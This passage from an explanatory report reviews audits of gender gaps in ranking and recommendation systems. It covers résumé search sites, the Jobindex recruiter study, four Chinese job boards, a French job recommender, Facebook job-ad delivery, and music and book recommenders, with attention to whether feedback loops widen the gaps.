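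### Earlier audits of résumé and freelance sites

Chen and colleagues (2018) examined an earlier generation of search tools in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*. They searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder, and collected data on 855,000 candidates. According to *The Resume Paradox* (2023), Chen's team found that men ranked higher on Indeed and Monster. The sites did not use gender as an input, so the difference must have come from something associated with gender.

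The analysis included candidates' education and experience. The study's supplement also describes measures of how many search keywords appeared in a candidate's current job title and skills list. Keyword matching could disadvantage a woman who describes the same work in different words. Past clicks could produce the same gap if a site used them. The researchers collected rankings but not click histories, so they could detect the gap but not decide between these explanations.

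Averages across many searches can also hide large gaps. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) reused data that Chen and colleagues collected from one résumé site. Men and women were balanced in the data as a whole, but their proportions varied widely between searches. A surplus of women in the results for other jobs doesn't help an employer looking for an electrical engineer.

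Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) come closer to describing a feedback loop in *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. In late 2015, they collected 3,707 worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with jobs such as cleaning and moving, and 9,788 from Fiverr, which sells online services such as translation. They paid people to judge each worker's gender and race from the profile photo. They compared workers' reviews, ratings and search positions, allowing for differences in experience.

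White women on TaskRabbit received 10% fewer reviews than white men with similar experience. On Fiverr, Black workers received 38% fewer reviews than white workers. Black workers also had lower ratings on both sites, although the difference on TaskRabbit was small, an average of 0.97 versus 0.98 out of 1.

On TaskRabbit, too, white women and Black men ranked lower than white men, while Asian workers ranked higher. Black women ranked higher than the separate results for women and for Black workers would predict. Which groups ranked lower also varied by city. Mic's news report *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* puts white men at an average place of 6.5 out of 15 and Black men at 7.4. As a rough guide, place 7.4 gets 5% less exposure than place 6.5 on the logarithmic curve and 12% less on the 1/j curve.

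Hannák and colleagues suspected that biased customer feedback was affecting TaskRabbit's rankings. The company acknowledged that its algorithm used reviews but said they carried relatively little weight, according to a news extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. TaskRabbit would then have two parts of a loop, in which customers treat groups differently and their feedback influences the next ranking. The loop would be complete if lower-ranked workers also lost bookings, and therefore reviews, but the researchers had no booking data to show this.

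The ranking results support this explanation less than they seem to, because the regression compared workers with similar ratings, numbers of reviews and numbers of completed tasks. Average ratings and review counts therefore can't easily explain any remaining group difference in rank. Profile clicks, the content of negative reviews or a worker's location still could. To measure the suspected loop, researchers would need to follow the same workers over time and see whether a drop in rank came before a drop in reviews.

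On Fiverr, the team found no link between rank and gender, race or anything else they measured. They found no link even with ratings, which the site said it used for its default order, so the lack of a link with gender or race is weak evidence that the ranking treated groups equally.

### Recruiters, an AI model, and both together

Unusually, the Jobindex study has data on both the ranking and what recruiters did with it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Kaya and Bogers, compares three ways of choosing candidates for 58,765 jobs. For each job, an AI model first recommended 100 people by matching the text of the advert to their CVs. Recruiters ignored the list for 21,695 jobs and searched the database themselves. For the other 37,070, they looked at some of the recommendations and then searched for more people.

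The study divides a woman's chance of selection by a man's, using everyone whose CV was online as the pool. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.80 means women's chances were 20% lower. The shorter list in the table contains only as many of the model's top candidates as the recruiter contacted for that job, usually around 20.

| Candidates | Recruiters alone | AI model alone | Recruiters who used the AI list |
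|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommended | – | 0.642 | – |
| Top of the AI list | – | 0.699 | – |
| Viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |

Women were under-represented in every set, but they were least under-represented among the people recruiters contacted. Unlike on LinkedIn, the top of the AI list was more balanced than the list as a whole.

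The gap came from which candidates recruiters viewed, not from whom they contacted afterwards. When recruiters worked alone, women were 31% less likely than men to be viewed but only 19% less likely to be contacted. Among candidates whose CVs were viewed, women were therefore about 18% more likely than men to be contacted (0.813 ÷ 0.687 ≈ 1.18). Recruiters couldn't see names, photos or gender, so this was probably not deliberate favouritism. The women they viewed may have been better matches on average.

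Using the same data, women would still be behind if Jobindex ranked people by total contacts, but they would move ahead if it ranked them by contacts per view, because that measure accounts for how often each person was seen. Which group a feedback loop favors can therefore depend on how a site counts feedback as well as on what recruiters prefer.

All of these ratios are hard to interpret because the pool includes everyone with a CV online, whether or not they could do the job. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, most suitable candidates would be men, and the ratio would be below 1 even if every recruiter chose perfectly. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing contacted candidates with people in the same job category. Men were still favoured in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women,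 but 1.39 for executive management. People in the same category may still have very different qualifications.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI model together produce a fairer selection than either alone. The advantage over recruiters alone is small, 0.854 against 0.813, and the comparison isn't a randomised experiment, because recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job looked and its industry.

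The two sets of jobs also appear to have differed before recruiters intervened, since the same model produced more balanced lists for the jobs in which recruiters went on to use them. The top of the AI list had a ratio of 0.710 for those jobs and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs in which recruiters ignored the list. This difference of about 0.03 is nearly as large as the combined method's 0.04 advantage, so much of the apparent benefit could come from the kind of job.

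Although the study covers 27 months, it can't detect a feedback loop through the model, because Jobindex never retrained the model in that time. The ratio at the top of the AI list rose slightly, by about 0.002 a month, but the researchers attribute this to changes in who had a CV online.

The model may still have inherited an earlier bias. It was trained on the responses of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so its data excluded people recruiters had passed over. Until September 2021, recruiters could see names and photos, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model reflects patterns from that period. They had no earlier version to compare it with. Jobindex could test for a feedback loop by retraining the model on the contacts from these 27 months and running the old and new versions on the same jobs. If the new version recommended fewer women, the loop would be widening the gap.

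## Do job boards show men and women different jobs?

Job boards also rank vacancies for job seekers. Researchers have found that Chinese job boards show slightly different jobs to men and women with identical profiles, and that Facebook has shown some job adverts almost entirely to one gender. There is less evidence that feedback widens these differences, and that evidence covers only a few weeks on the Chinese boards.

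On a job board, the exposure gap is the difference between a vacancy's exposure among women and its exposure among men. Candidates compete for places on a recruiter's list, so one can move up only if another moves down. Unlike candidates, job seekers don't compete for places, because each gets their own list and a board can put the same vacancy first on all of them.

Suppose a job board has two accounting jobs, one of which pays 10% more than the other, and it lists the better-paid job first for men and second for women. On the logarithmic curve, that job has an exposure of 1.00 among men and 0.63 among women. Both groups see the same two jobs, but the average salary, weighted by exposure, is 2% lower for women.

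### Identical profiles on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they ran 1,120 pairs of fictitious profiles, each with one man and one woman. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, experience, current pay and city, and sought the same occupation in the same industry. They differed only in declared gender and in the name chosen to match it.

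The boards recommended mostly the same jobs to the man and the woman in each pair, with 87.6% of the ads on one person's list also appearing on the other's. The table compares the women's ads with the men's, first for ads that only one of the pair saw and then for all recommended ads.

| Women's ads compared with men's | Ads only one of the pair saw | All recommended ads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
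| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Employers with 1,000 or more staff | 7.2% less common | 1.0% less common |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because the shared ads contribute no difference. A 1.5% pay gap in 12.4% of the ads is a 0.2% gap overall, or about 390 yuan a year on an average advertised salary of 206,000 yuan. The overall gap in experience is about a week. Differences in experience and employer size were large enough to explain the whole pay gap, so the boards don't seem to have been showing women worse-paid versions of the same job.

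To measure stereotypes, Zhang and Kuhn took the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads and found 58 that appeared significantly more often in one gender's ads. Mentions of patience, carefulness, assisting, maternity leave and the applicant's figure were more common in ads that only the woman saw, while mentions of leadership, night work, commission and working under pressure were more common in ads that only the man saw. Each word got a score from 0 to 4 for the number of outside sources (a set of published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT) that classed it as stereotypical. An ad's score was the sum of its words' scores.

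The main index counts only the 58 words already known to differ between the men's and women's ads, which makes a large gap more likely. The stereotyping was still clear when Zhang and Kuhn used all 172 words, but the gap in female content among the ads only one person saw fell by about 30%, from 0.58 to 0.41 standard deviations. Across all ads, the smaller gap is about 0.05 standard deviations.

None of these figures accounts for an ad's position in the list. The two people in a pair had different ads in 61% of positions, but that figure is hard to interpret because one extra ad at the top of a list moves every ad below it down a position. If better-paid jobs tended to rank higher on men's lists, the gap in exposure would be larger than the 0.2% gap in pay suggests.

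The design also limited how large the gaps could be. Both people in a pair asked for the same narrow kind of job, so the experiment couldn't detect a board steering women out of engineering and into administration. The profiles were also for fairly well-paid workers in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

### Profile content, applications and recruiters' reactions

A board could recommend different jobs to the two people because their profiles match different ads, because recruiters treated the profiles differently, or because the two applied for different jobs. Zhang and Kuhn separated these causes by controlling when each kind of information became available.

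The researchers published both profiles at the same moment and saved the first recommendations before anyone had acted. They then left the profiles alone for two weeks, while recruiters could find and open them. Next, they logged in, saved the top ten jobs, applied to all ten, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten. They repeated these steps after four weeks and after six.

| When the lists were saved | New information the board could use | Ads only one of the pair saw |
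|---|---|---|
| On publication | Contents of the profile | 9.7% |
| After two weeks | Recruiters' reactions to the profile | 12.2% |
| Seconds later, after ten applications | The person's own applications | 12.9% |
| After six weeks and 30 applications | More of both | 17.6% |

The first lists shown to men and women already differed. Among the ads that only one person saw, the women's had 0.55 standard deviations more female content, nearly the same as the 0.58 for the whole experiment. The gaps in experience and employer size were also about as large as they ever became. The pay gap was somewhat smaller, and too uncertain in this small sample to distinguish from zero. As the profiles differed only in gender and name, the boards must have been using gender or name to match people to jobs. Zhang and Kuhn think it was the declared gender, which every profile had to include and which Chinese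 boards are legally allowed to use.

The gap in female content across the whole top ten, including the ads both people saw, then grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations on publication to about 0.07 after two weeks and more than 0.10 after six. Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content matching accounts for essentially all the gaps they measured. This is true of the average difference between ads shown only to the man and ads shown only to the woman. But the boards also showed more of these unshared ads over time, so the gap across the whole top ten more than doubled.

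No other gap had a significant trend. The others may still have changed, but the two sets of ads differed far less in pay and experience than in female content, so changes in those gaps would have been harder to detect.

Recruiters may have caused some of the growth. If recruiters for jobs with flexible hours are more likely to open a woman's profile, and the board then recommends those recruiters' jobs to her, she will see more jobs with flexible hours. The share of ads that only one person in a pair saw rose most in the first two weeks, when recruiters' reactions were the only new information, but the increase in female content during those weeks could have been due to chance (p = 0.105). Pairs whose profiles got more views also saw more differing ads afterwards, and a larger gap in female content. But profiles in occupations with many vacancies may get both more views and more varied recommendations.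 Among pairs in the same occupation and on the same board, the link between views and differing ads was 40% weaker, though still significant.

The refresh is the fairest test of learning from applications because recruiters had only seconds to react. Men's and women's lists diverged significantly over these refreshes, but the gap did not widen significantly for any of the six job characteristics the researchers tracked. The evidence that applications increased stereotyping comes from the longer trend between the second and sixth weeks, when recruiters were also reacting. Most of that trend came from the two boards with the most skilled users.

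The experiment had no same-gender pairs, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 9.7% to 17.6% was due to gender. Even two identical men can be shown different jobs if different recruiters happen to open their profiles, or if the board spreads applicants across vacancies to avoid crowding. Chance can't easily explain the gap in female content, though, since it would be as likely to favour one gender as the other.

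### What six weeks with new profiles can't show

The early gap may come from an older feedback loop. A board can train its matching model on years of applications and recruiters' clicks, then use it on a profile that nobody has seen yet. Zhang and Kuhn count this as content matching because their experiment could isolate only reactions to the new profiles. Their results show that recent feedback on a new profile adds little to most gaps, but older feedback may still have contributed to them.

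They also warn that recommendations can make it look as if men and women chose different jobs. If a board shows a job to fewer women, fewer women will apply for it, and a model trained on those applications could treat the smaller number of applications as a lack of interest.

The fictitious job seekers also applied to whatever the board put in the top ten, whereas real applicants are usually more selective. A woman who skipped the administrative jobs and applied for management posts might have been shown more management posts as a result. Someone with conventional preferences might have shifted the recommendations the other way. All four boards also suggest similar jobs immediately after an application, and three of them let people apply to the whole set at once. The experiment didn't follow those suggestions, so it didn't measure their feedback effects, which could act faster.

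A board that uses gender to choose which jobs to show is guessing at preferences the person hasn't stated. The guess may save time for a woman who wants regular hours, but makes the search harder for one who would rather travel and earn commission. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards could instead ask people about hours, travel and similar conditions, which would serve both women better.

### A French system trained on hires

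Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, studied a system that, unlike the Chinese boards, did not have gender available as an input. They developed it with the French public employment service and trained it on about 242,000 past hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. The service was not using it to advise job seekers, so the results describe what the system would have recommended.

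With gender left out, features such as education, desired pay and occupation still carried information about it. A separate model could use them to predict a job seeker's gender correctly about 88% of the time. The researchers examined the top recommendation for each of 358,682 people registered in one week. They then compared only people whose gender was hard to predict with near certainty, and adjusted for their qualifications and stated preferences, including occupation, pay, hours and location.

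| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.3% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Permanent contract | 4.0 points less often | 1.4 points less often |
| Occupation where under 20% of job seekers are women | 41 points less often | 3.3 points less often |
| Distance from home | 0.5 km closer | 0.4 km farther |
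| Fit with stated criteria, from 0 to 1 | 0.028 lower | 0.011 lower |

Most of the difference therefore matched what people had asked for and were qualified to do. The last row is harder to justify by preference, because the jobs shown to women fitted their criteria slightly less well than the jobs shown to men fitted theirs.

The adjusted figures don't fully separate fair differences from unfair ones. A woman may ask for lower pay because she expects employers to offer her less, and the adjustment counts the resulting gap as her choice. The system also used work experience, family details and the text of CVs, so some of the remaining gap may reflect relevant differences between people that the adjustment left out. The Chinese experiment avoided this problem by using identical profiles, but these were fictitious, unlike the French job seekers.

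Bied and colleagues also checked whether the system exaggerated the patterns in its training data. They looked at people who had found jobs and compared the system's top recommendation with the job each person got, again adjusting for qualifications and search criteria. Women took jobs in male-dominated occupations 14.1 percentage points less often than comparable men, but the gap in the recommendations was 5.8 points. Women worked 1.1 fewer hours a week than comparable men in the jobs they took, and the gap in the recommended jobs was 0.7 hours. The pay gap was 1.0% in the jobs people took and 0.5% in the recommended ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the recommendations with the jobs people had applied for gave similar results.

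The system reproduced part of the existing pattern without amplifying it. But this result comes from a single round of training, so it can't show whether a feedback loop would develop if the employment service used the recommendations.

### Removing the traces of gender

Since the system could infer gender from other information, Bied and colleagues tried to stop it from doing so. They added a second neural network, trained to predict a person's gender from the first network's internal summary of the person and the job. During training, they penalized the first network whenever the second one predicted gender well. With the strongest penalty, the predictions were right only 53% of the time, no better than always predicting "woman", since women made up 53% of the people tested.

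Among people who had found jobs, adjustment reduced the gap in male-dominated occupations from 23.6 points to 4.7, the gap in hours from 1.9 a week to 0.3, and the pay gap from 1.2% to 0.1%. The gaps in occupation, hours, contract type and fit remained statistically significant.

The recommendations also became slightly less accurate. The share of cases in which the top 20 suggestions included the job a person got fell from 35.1% to 33.5%. The drop was slightly larger for women (36.6% to 34.8%) than for men (33.3% to 32.0%). This measure counts a recommendation as correct only if it matches a past hire, so a system would get no credit for suggesting any suitable jobs that employers or the women themselves had overlooked.

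Hiding gender may not be what narrowed the gaps. Nearly all of the improvement came at the weakest penalty, when the second network still predicted gender correctly 85% of the time. Stronger penalties hid gender much better but hardly changed the gaps in occupation or hours. The extra training may have changed the recommendations in some other way.

The method also doesn't account for why a feature is associated with gender, so it discourages the system from using a woman's stated wish for part-time work as well as, for example, the phrasing of her CV. Bied and colleagues suggest that job seekers may ignore recommendations that differ too much from what they want, in which case the system would lose accuracy without reducing inequality.

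### Job adverts on Facebook

On a job board, people say what work they are looking for. Facebook shows job adverts to people who may not be looking at all, and chooses among them partly by predicting who will respond. Whenever someone opens the site, the ads that could appear in a given place compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Facebook's owner, Meta:

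total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. It has the same role as estimated relevance in a ranked list. Suppose an employer bids $10 for a click, and the platform predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth $0.20 when shown to a man and $0.16 when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth $0.18, the employer's ad wins every auction to reach a man and none to reach a woman. The value of rival ads varies between auctions, so the split is rarely this complete, but a small difference in predicted clicks can still produce a large difference in who sees the job.

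In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook ads for 11 kinds of work, using five different pictures for each. They ran all the ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and asked Facebook to find people who would click. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs one that was 75% Black.

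Keeping the budgets equal mattered because some users cost more to reach. In a separate test with identical ads, the cheapest campaigns reached audiences over 55% male, and the most expensive reached audiences under 45% male. An employer with a small budget could therefore miss women simply because other advertisers outbid it.

Facebook's predictions skewed ad audiences before users reacted. Ali and colleagues ran one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, and the gender balance of their audiences differed from the start. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the balance reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before. They also made stereotypically male and female pictures almost fully transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they aimed these at all US users, the audiences were still about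 60% male for the male pictures and about 45% male for the female ones. Software must have classified the pictures, since people couldn't see what was in them.

These tests rule out reactions to the new ads as the initial cause. As with the first lists on the Chinese boards, they can't rule out older feedback, because the software may have used clicks on earlier ads to learn which pictures appeal to men.

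### Same job, different employer

Facebook could answer that more men than women want lumber jobs or are qualified for them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed this by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies whose workforces had different gender mixes. They paired delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were male, with drivers at Instacart, where more than half were female. They also paired software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If the platform considered only qualifications, the two ads in each pair should have reached similar audiences.

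The researchers ran each pair of job ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with both platforms set to find likely applicants. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, with more women seeing the ad from the company or industry that employed more women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant difference. The ninth was barely significant, and nine such tests have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

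The evidence of equal treatment on LinkedIn is weaker than the evidence of skew on Facebook. LinkedIn doesn't report the gender of an ad's audience, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from users' counties. In the runs with published counts, LinkedIn withheld the county for between 31% and 44% of views. The remaining samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of about seven percentage points. The comparison also depends on the two jobs in a pair appealing equally to men and women with the same skills. Someone may prefer selling jewellery to selling cars for reasons unrelated to ability, and a platform that predicts clicks will pick up that preference.

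The researchers repeated the Facebook tests, this time asking the platform to show the ads to as many people as possible instead of finding likely applicants. The differences shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons. An employer's request for applicants can therefore increase the skew, but Facebook's own choices produced some even without it.

The Facebook gaps are much larger than those on the Chinese boards, but the two aren't comparable. The Chinese figures are average differences between the long lists of jobs shown to men and women who had asked for the same work, while the Facebook figures describe who saw one particular ad. A job can have a very uneven audience even if the average pay of all the jobs men and women see is nearly the same.

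### What has changed since the audits?

In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to bring each ad's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta later voluntarily extended the resulting system to job and credit ads. The system checks who has seen an ad so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shift the balance. If men and women should each receive half of an ad's views but men have received 40%, the variance is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men.

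The settlement's targets are based on how many times an ad is viewed, not how many people see it. Suppose an ad has had 600 views from women and 400 from men, and the target is an even split. Meta could show it another 200 times to men who have already seen it, which would meet the target without telling any more men about the job. It could also have shown the ad to fewer women, leaving 400 views from each group. Imana and colleagues call the second outcome "leveling down" because it reduces one group's exposure without increasing the other's.

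In tests that ran the same ads with and without Meta's system, the system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so fewer people learned about the opportunity on a fixed budget. A tested alternative, which divided an ad's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The legally binding targets and the outside reviewer cover only housing ads, so there is no equivalent check on whether the voluntary system works for job ads.

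European regulators have since ruled against Meta over job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had advertised real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral words and pictures, and found that ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for teachers mostly to women. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, a Turkish news agency report from October 2026, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants says the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Meta had discriminated by gender, but did not find discrimination by age. According to the lawyer, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who saw which ads.

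Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In late 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully and gave Meta three months to fix the problem.

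## Which groups gain and lose exposure on content platforms?

Content platforms rank songs, books, posts and accounts, and no group loses exposure in all of these rankings. In music and books, women's share of recommendations has mostly been within a few percentage points of their share of what users choose on their own, sometimes above and sometimes below. Most of the gap between men and women exists before any ranking, because there are fewer female artists and authors than male ones.

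### Supply, preference and ranking

A group can lose exposure because it makes less of the content, because users prefer other content, or because the ranking shows the group's content less often than users would choose it. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) gives figures for all three. The study used listening histories from the music site Last.fm, covering about 112,000 people and 33,000 solo artists. A widely used algorithm called ALS recommended ten artists to each person. ALS describes each listener and each artist with a few hundred numbers and predicts a match from how well the two sets fit.

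| Measure | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Artists available (from lists drawn at random) | 23.3% |
| What people listened to | 25.3% |
| Artists recommended by ALS | 25.4% |

Women's share of artists is 26.7 percentage points below an equal split. Listeners' choices narrow the gap by 2.0 points, and the algorithm narrows it by another 0.2. If we average within each group, as we did for job candidates, and count every place in the list equally, women get 12% more recommendations per artist than men.

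Whether 25% is a fair share depends on the baseline. One of the nine musicians Ferraro and colleagues interviewed used half as the standard, because women are half of the world's population. A baseline of supply or past listening already includes the existing imbalance.

*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) turns the last step of this comparison into a formula, which works for any group:

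ranking's contribution = average over users of (group's share of recommendations − group's share of what the user chose)

A positive figure means the system shows the group more than users choose it unaided. But the system also influences those choices. Someone may play a song from her library today because the site recommended it last year, and the formula then counts the effect of that recommendation as her preference. The system can also affect supply, since artists whom nobody hears may give up.

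### Why does the first woman appear so late?

A group's share of recommendations does not show how highly its members are ranked. In the ALS lists, the first woman appeared after an average of 6.8 artists, and the first man after 0.6. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the two groups' exposure is unbalanced. Part of this imbalance arises because there are fewer women. In randomly drawn lists, the first woman appeared after an average of 3.3 artists, and the first man after 0.3.

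The rest may show that the algorithm pushes women down, but differences between listeners could also produce it. Suppose 30% of listeners like mostly female artists and get lists that are 60% women, while the other 70% get lists that are 10% women. Gender doesn't affect the order within any list. Women then have 25% of all places. The first group sees an average of 0.67 men before the first woman, and the second group sees nine, so the overall average is 6.5. Listeners see an average of 0.5 women before the first man. Both overall averages are close to what Ferraro and colleagues found.

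The position of the first man supports this explanation, because he appears later than in a random list. If the algorithm simply moved women down in every list, he would appear earlier. The pattern is stronger in lists of 100 tracks, where the first track by a woman had 24.9 others above it and the first by a man had 4.7, compared with 3.6 and 0.3 in random lists. Several tracks by one artist probably sit together in these lists, which delays the first track by anyone of the other gender. Many listeners therefore see a long run of men before the first woman, but these averages don't show whether ALS ranks women below men whom the same listener would like equally.

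Recommending the same popular artists to everyone, a much cruder method than ALS, raised women's share of exposure to 32% and usually put a woman in first place. In lists of popular tracks, women's share was 67%, but those lists included only 130 different tracks by women, compared with 18,825 in the ALS lists. A few stars received nearly all of the extra exposure, and the Music Lab charts suggest that luck may have helped determine which artists became stars. The popular lists also matched people's tastes far less well. The top artist on the popular list was one the person actually listened to 10% of the time, compared with 45% for ALS.

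### Different algorithms, different shares for women authors

Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, tested several algorithms on the same readers, combining library records with data from Amazon and the reading communities BookCrossing and GoodReads. Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender was on record. On GoodReads, they wrote 37.7% of the books, and their books made up 48.2% of the entries that readers had rated or added to their shelves.

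Part of the rise from 22.7% to 37.7% could reflect the kinds of book people read for pleasure, so the rise doesn't mean that readers prefer women authors. The Library of Congress probably holds many academic and technical works that few people would log on a reading site, and more of those may be by men.

For each dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 readers and had every algorithm recommend 50 books to each reader. The table shows women's share when the algorithms treated any rating or shelf entry as a sign of interest. The user-based method recommends what similar readers chose, and the item-based method recommends books that attract the same readers as the books a person already has. BPR learns to rank books a reader chose above books they didn't.

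| Women's share of | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books on the site | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| The average reader's books | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| User-based recommendations | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Item-based recommendations | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| ALS recommendations | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| BPR recommendations | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Most popular books | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |

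With samples of this size, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The item-based method had a clearer effect, raising women's share by about four points on GoodReads and BookCrossing but lowering it by about three on Amazon. We therefore can't say whether an algorithm is good or bad for women without knowing which site will use it.

On GoodReads, the item-based and user-based methods were almost equally good at finding a book that the reader had chosen and the researchers had hidden, but women got 49% of the recommendations from one and 42% from the other. An engineer who chose between them on accuracy alone would also be deciding women's share, probably without noticing.

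The averages also hide large differences between readers. Ekstrand and Kluver measured how closely each reader's recommendations followed her own habits, using the log-odds of a share p, which is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

log-odds of women's share in recommendations = b + s × log-odds of women's share in the reader's books

If b is 0 and s is 1, the recommendations have the same share of books by women as the reader's own books. If b stays at 0 and s falls to 0.5, a reader whose books are 80% by women gets recommendations that are 67% by women, and one whose books are 20% by women gets 33%. Most of the algorithms in the table had an s above 0.5, so they preserved much of each reader's existing preference.

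Algorithms that learned from star ratings followed readers' habits less closely and favoured books by men more. A reader with equal numbers of books by men and women got more recommendations for books by men. On GoodReads, the user-based method cut women's share from 45% of the average reader's rated books to 36% of recommendations. But that version almost never found the hidden book, so sites would be unlikely to use it.

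Ekstrand and Kluver could identify the author's gender for only about 35% of the books on GoodReads and 29% of those on Amazon, and they didn't know whether the gender balance was different among the rest.

### Spotify: chosen and recommended streams

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, by Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, compares streams that listeners chose themselves, by searching or opening their own library, with streams from playlists made by editors or algorithms. Two of the three researchers worked at Spotify, which gave them data that outsiders lack. Over 30 days starting in early April 2020, women and mixed-gender groups received 21.75% of the chosen streams and 23.55% of the recommended ones, so the gap was slightly narrower in recommendations.

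Genre may explain this. About 40% of pop streams involved a woman, compared with 5% of rap and hip-hop streams. If 48% of the streams people chose were pop and 52% were rap and hip-hop, women would get 21.8% of them. On playlists with 53% pop and 47% rap and hip-hop, women would get 23.6%, even if their share within each genre stayed the same. The researchers report genre figures only for chosen and recommended streams combined, so we can't check whether genre explains the difference.

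In *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender*, an undated web tally, women and mixed-gender groups received 23.1% of the streams that listeners chose and 23.2% of streams from editors' playlists, but only 19.7% of streams from Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist. This suggests that one product can widen the gap even when another on the same service does not.

In the same tally, women and mixed groups account for 31.9% of female listeners' streams and 19.2% of male listeners' streams. If more men use Discover Weekly, its figure would be lower, but men would have to account for about 96% of its streams to explain the whole drop, and they account for roughly 69% of streams overall. A likelier explanation is that a discovery playlist leaves out the stars a listener already knows, including some of the women people choose most often. Epps-Darling and colleagues found that women and mixed groups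 were scarcer among moderately popular artists than among little-known ones, but that solo women were better represented again among superstars.

The two sources conflict on listeners. In a sample of 200,000 Americans, Epps-Darling and colleagues found that male and female listeners did not differ significantly in the share of women artists they played. A difference of almost 13 points should be obvious in a sample that large, so either they measured different things or one of the sources is wrong.

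In the same sample, people whose algorithmic playlists contained more women artists also chose more women artists on their own, and the link was stronger for male listeners. Recommendations could have changed people's habits, but habits could equally have shaped the recommendations, because the algorithm learns from what people choose and both figures cover the same 28 days.

### When editors rank the songs

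To isolate the ranking's contribution to exposure gaps, *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) compares songs that Spotify's editors placed at the same rank. Every Friday, the editors rank new songs on a playlist for each country. Two songs ranked 12th on different lists get similar exposure. If women's songs then attract fewer streams than men's songs at the same rank, the editors have ranked the women's songs higher than their eventual popularity warrants.

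The study covers 5,736 songs in the top 20 of the lists in 26 countries in 2017. On average, songs by women ranked 1.4 places higher than their later streams warranted. This advantage appeared only among songs outside the top ten, where the extra exposure is worth less. Songs from independent record labels had a larger advantage, about two places, although independent labels had complained of bias against them.

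The researchers also expressed the advantage as a weight, with editors ranking songs as if each stream of a song by a woman counted 10% more than a stream of a song by a man. Suppose a man's song can expect 100,000 streams from a given position and a woman's song can expect 95,000. With the weight, her song counts as 104,500 streams and ranks above his.

When researchers compare songs by their visible features, they may miss something the editors know about a song. This method avoids that problem, but it takes listeners' behaviour as the standard. If some listeners skip songs because the singer is a woman, editors would appear to favour women even if they ranked songs purely on musical quality. The test also covers only songs the editors had already chosen, so it can't detect whether they overlooked women when choosing.

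### Does retraining widen the gap?

The studies above compared one round of recommendations with what people chose. To test for a feedback loop, Ferraro and colleagues simulated 20 rounds in which everyone listened to all ten recommended artists and the algorithm then retrained on the results. Bauer and Ferraro repeated the simulation in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* with 220,000 listeners and 12,900 artists, about a third of them women. Without any correction, women's share of the recommendations and the average position of the first woman stayed stable throughout.

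The gap persisted but didn't grow. The loop reduced variety, with the number of different artists in people's top tens falling quickly over the first three rounds and then levelling off. The number of different women in the top 100 changed little.

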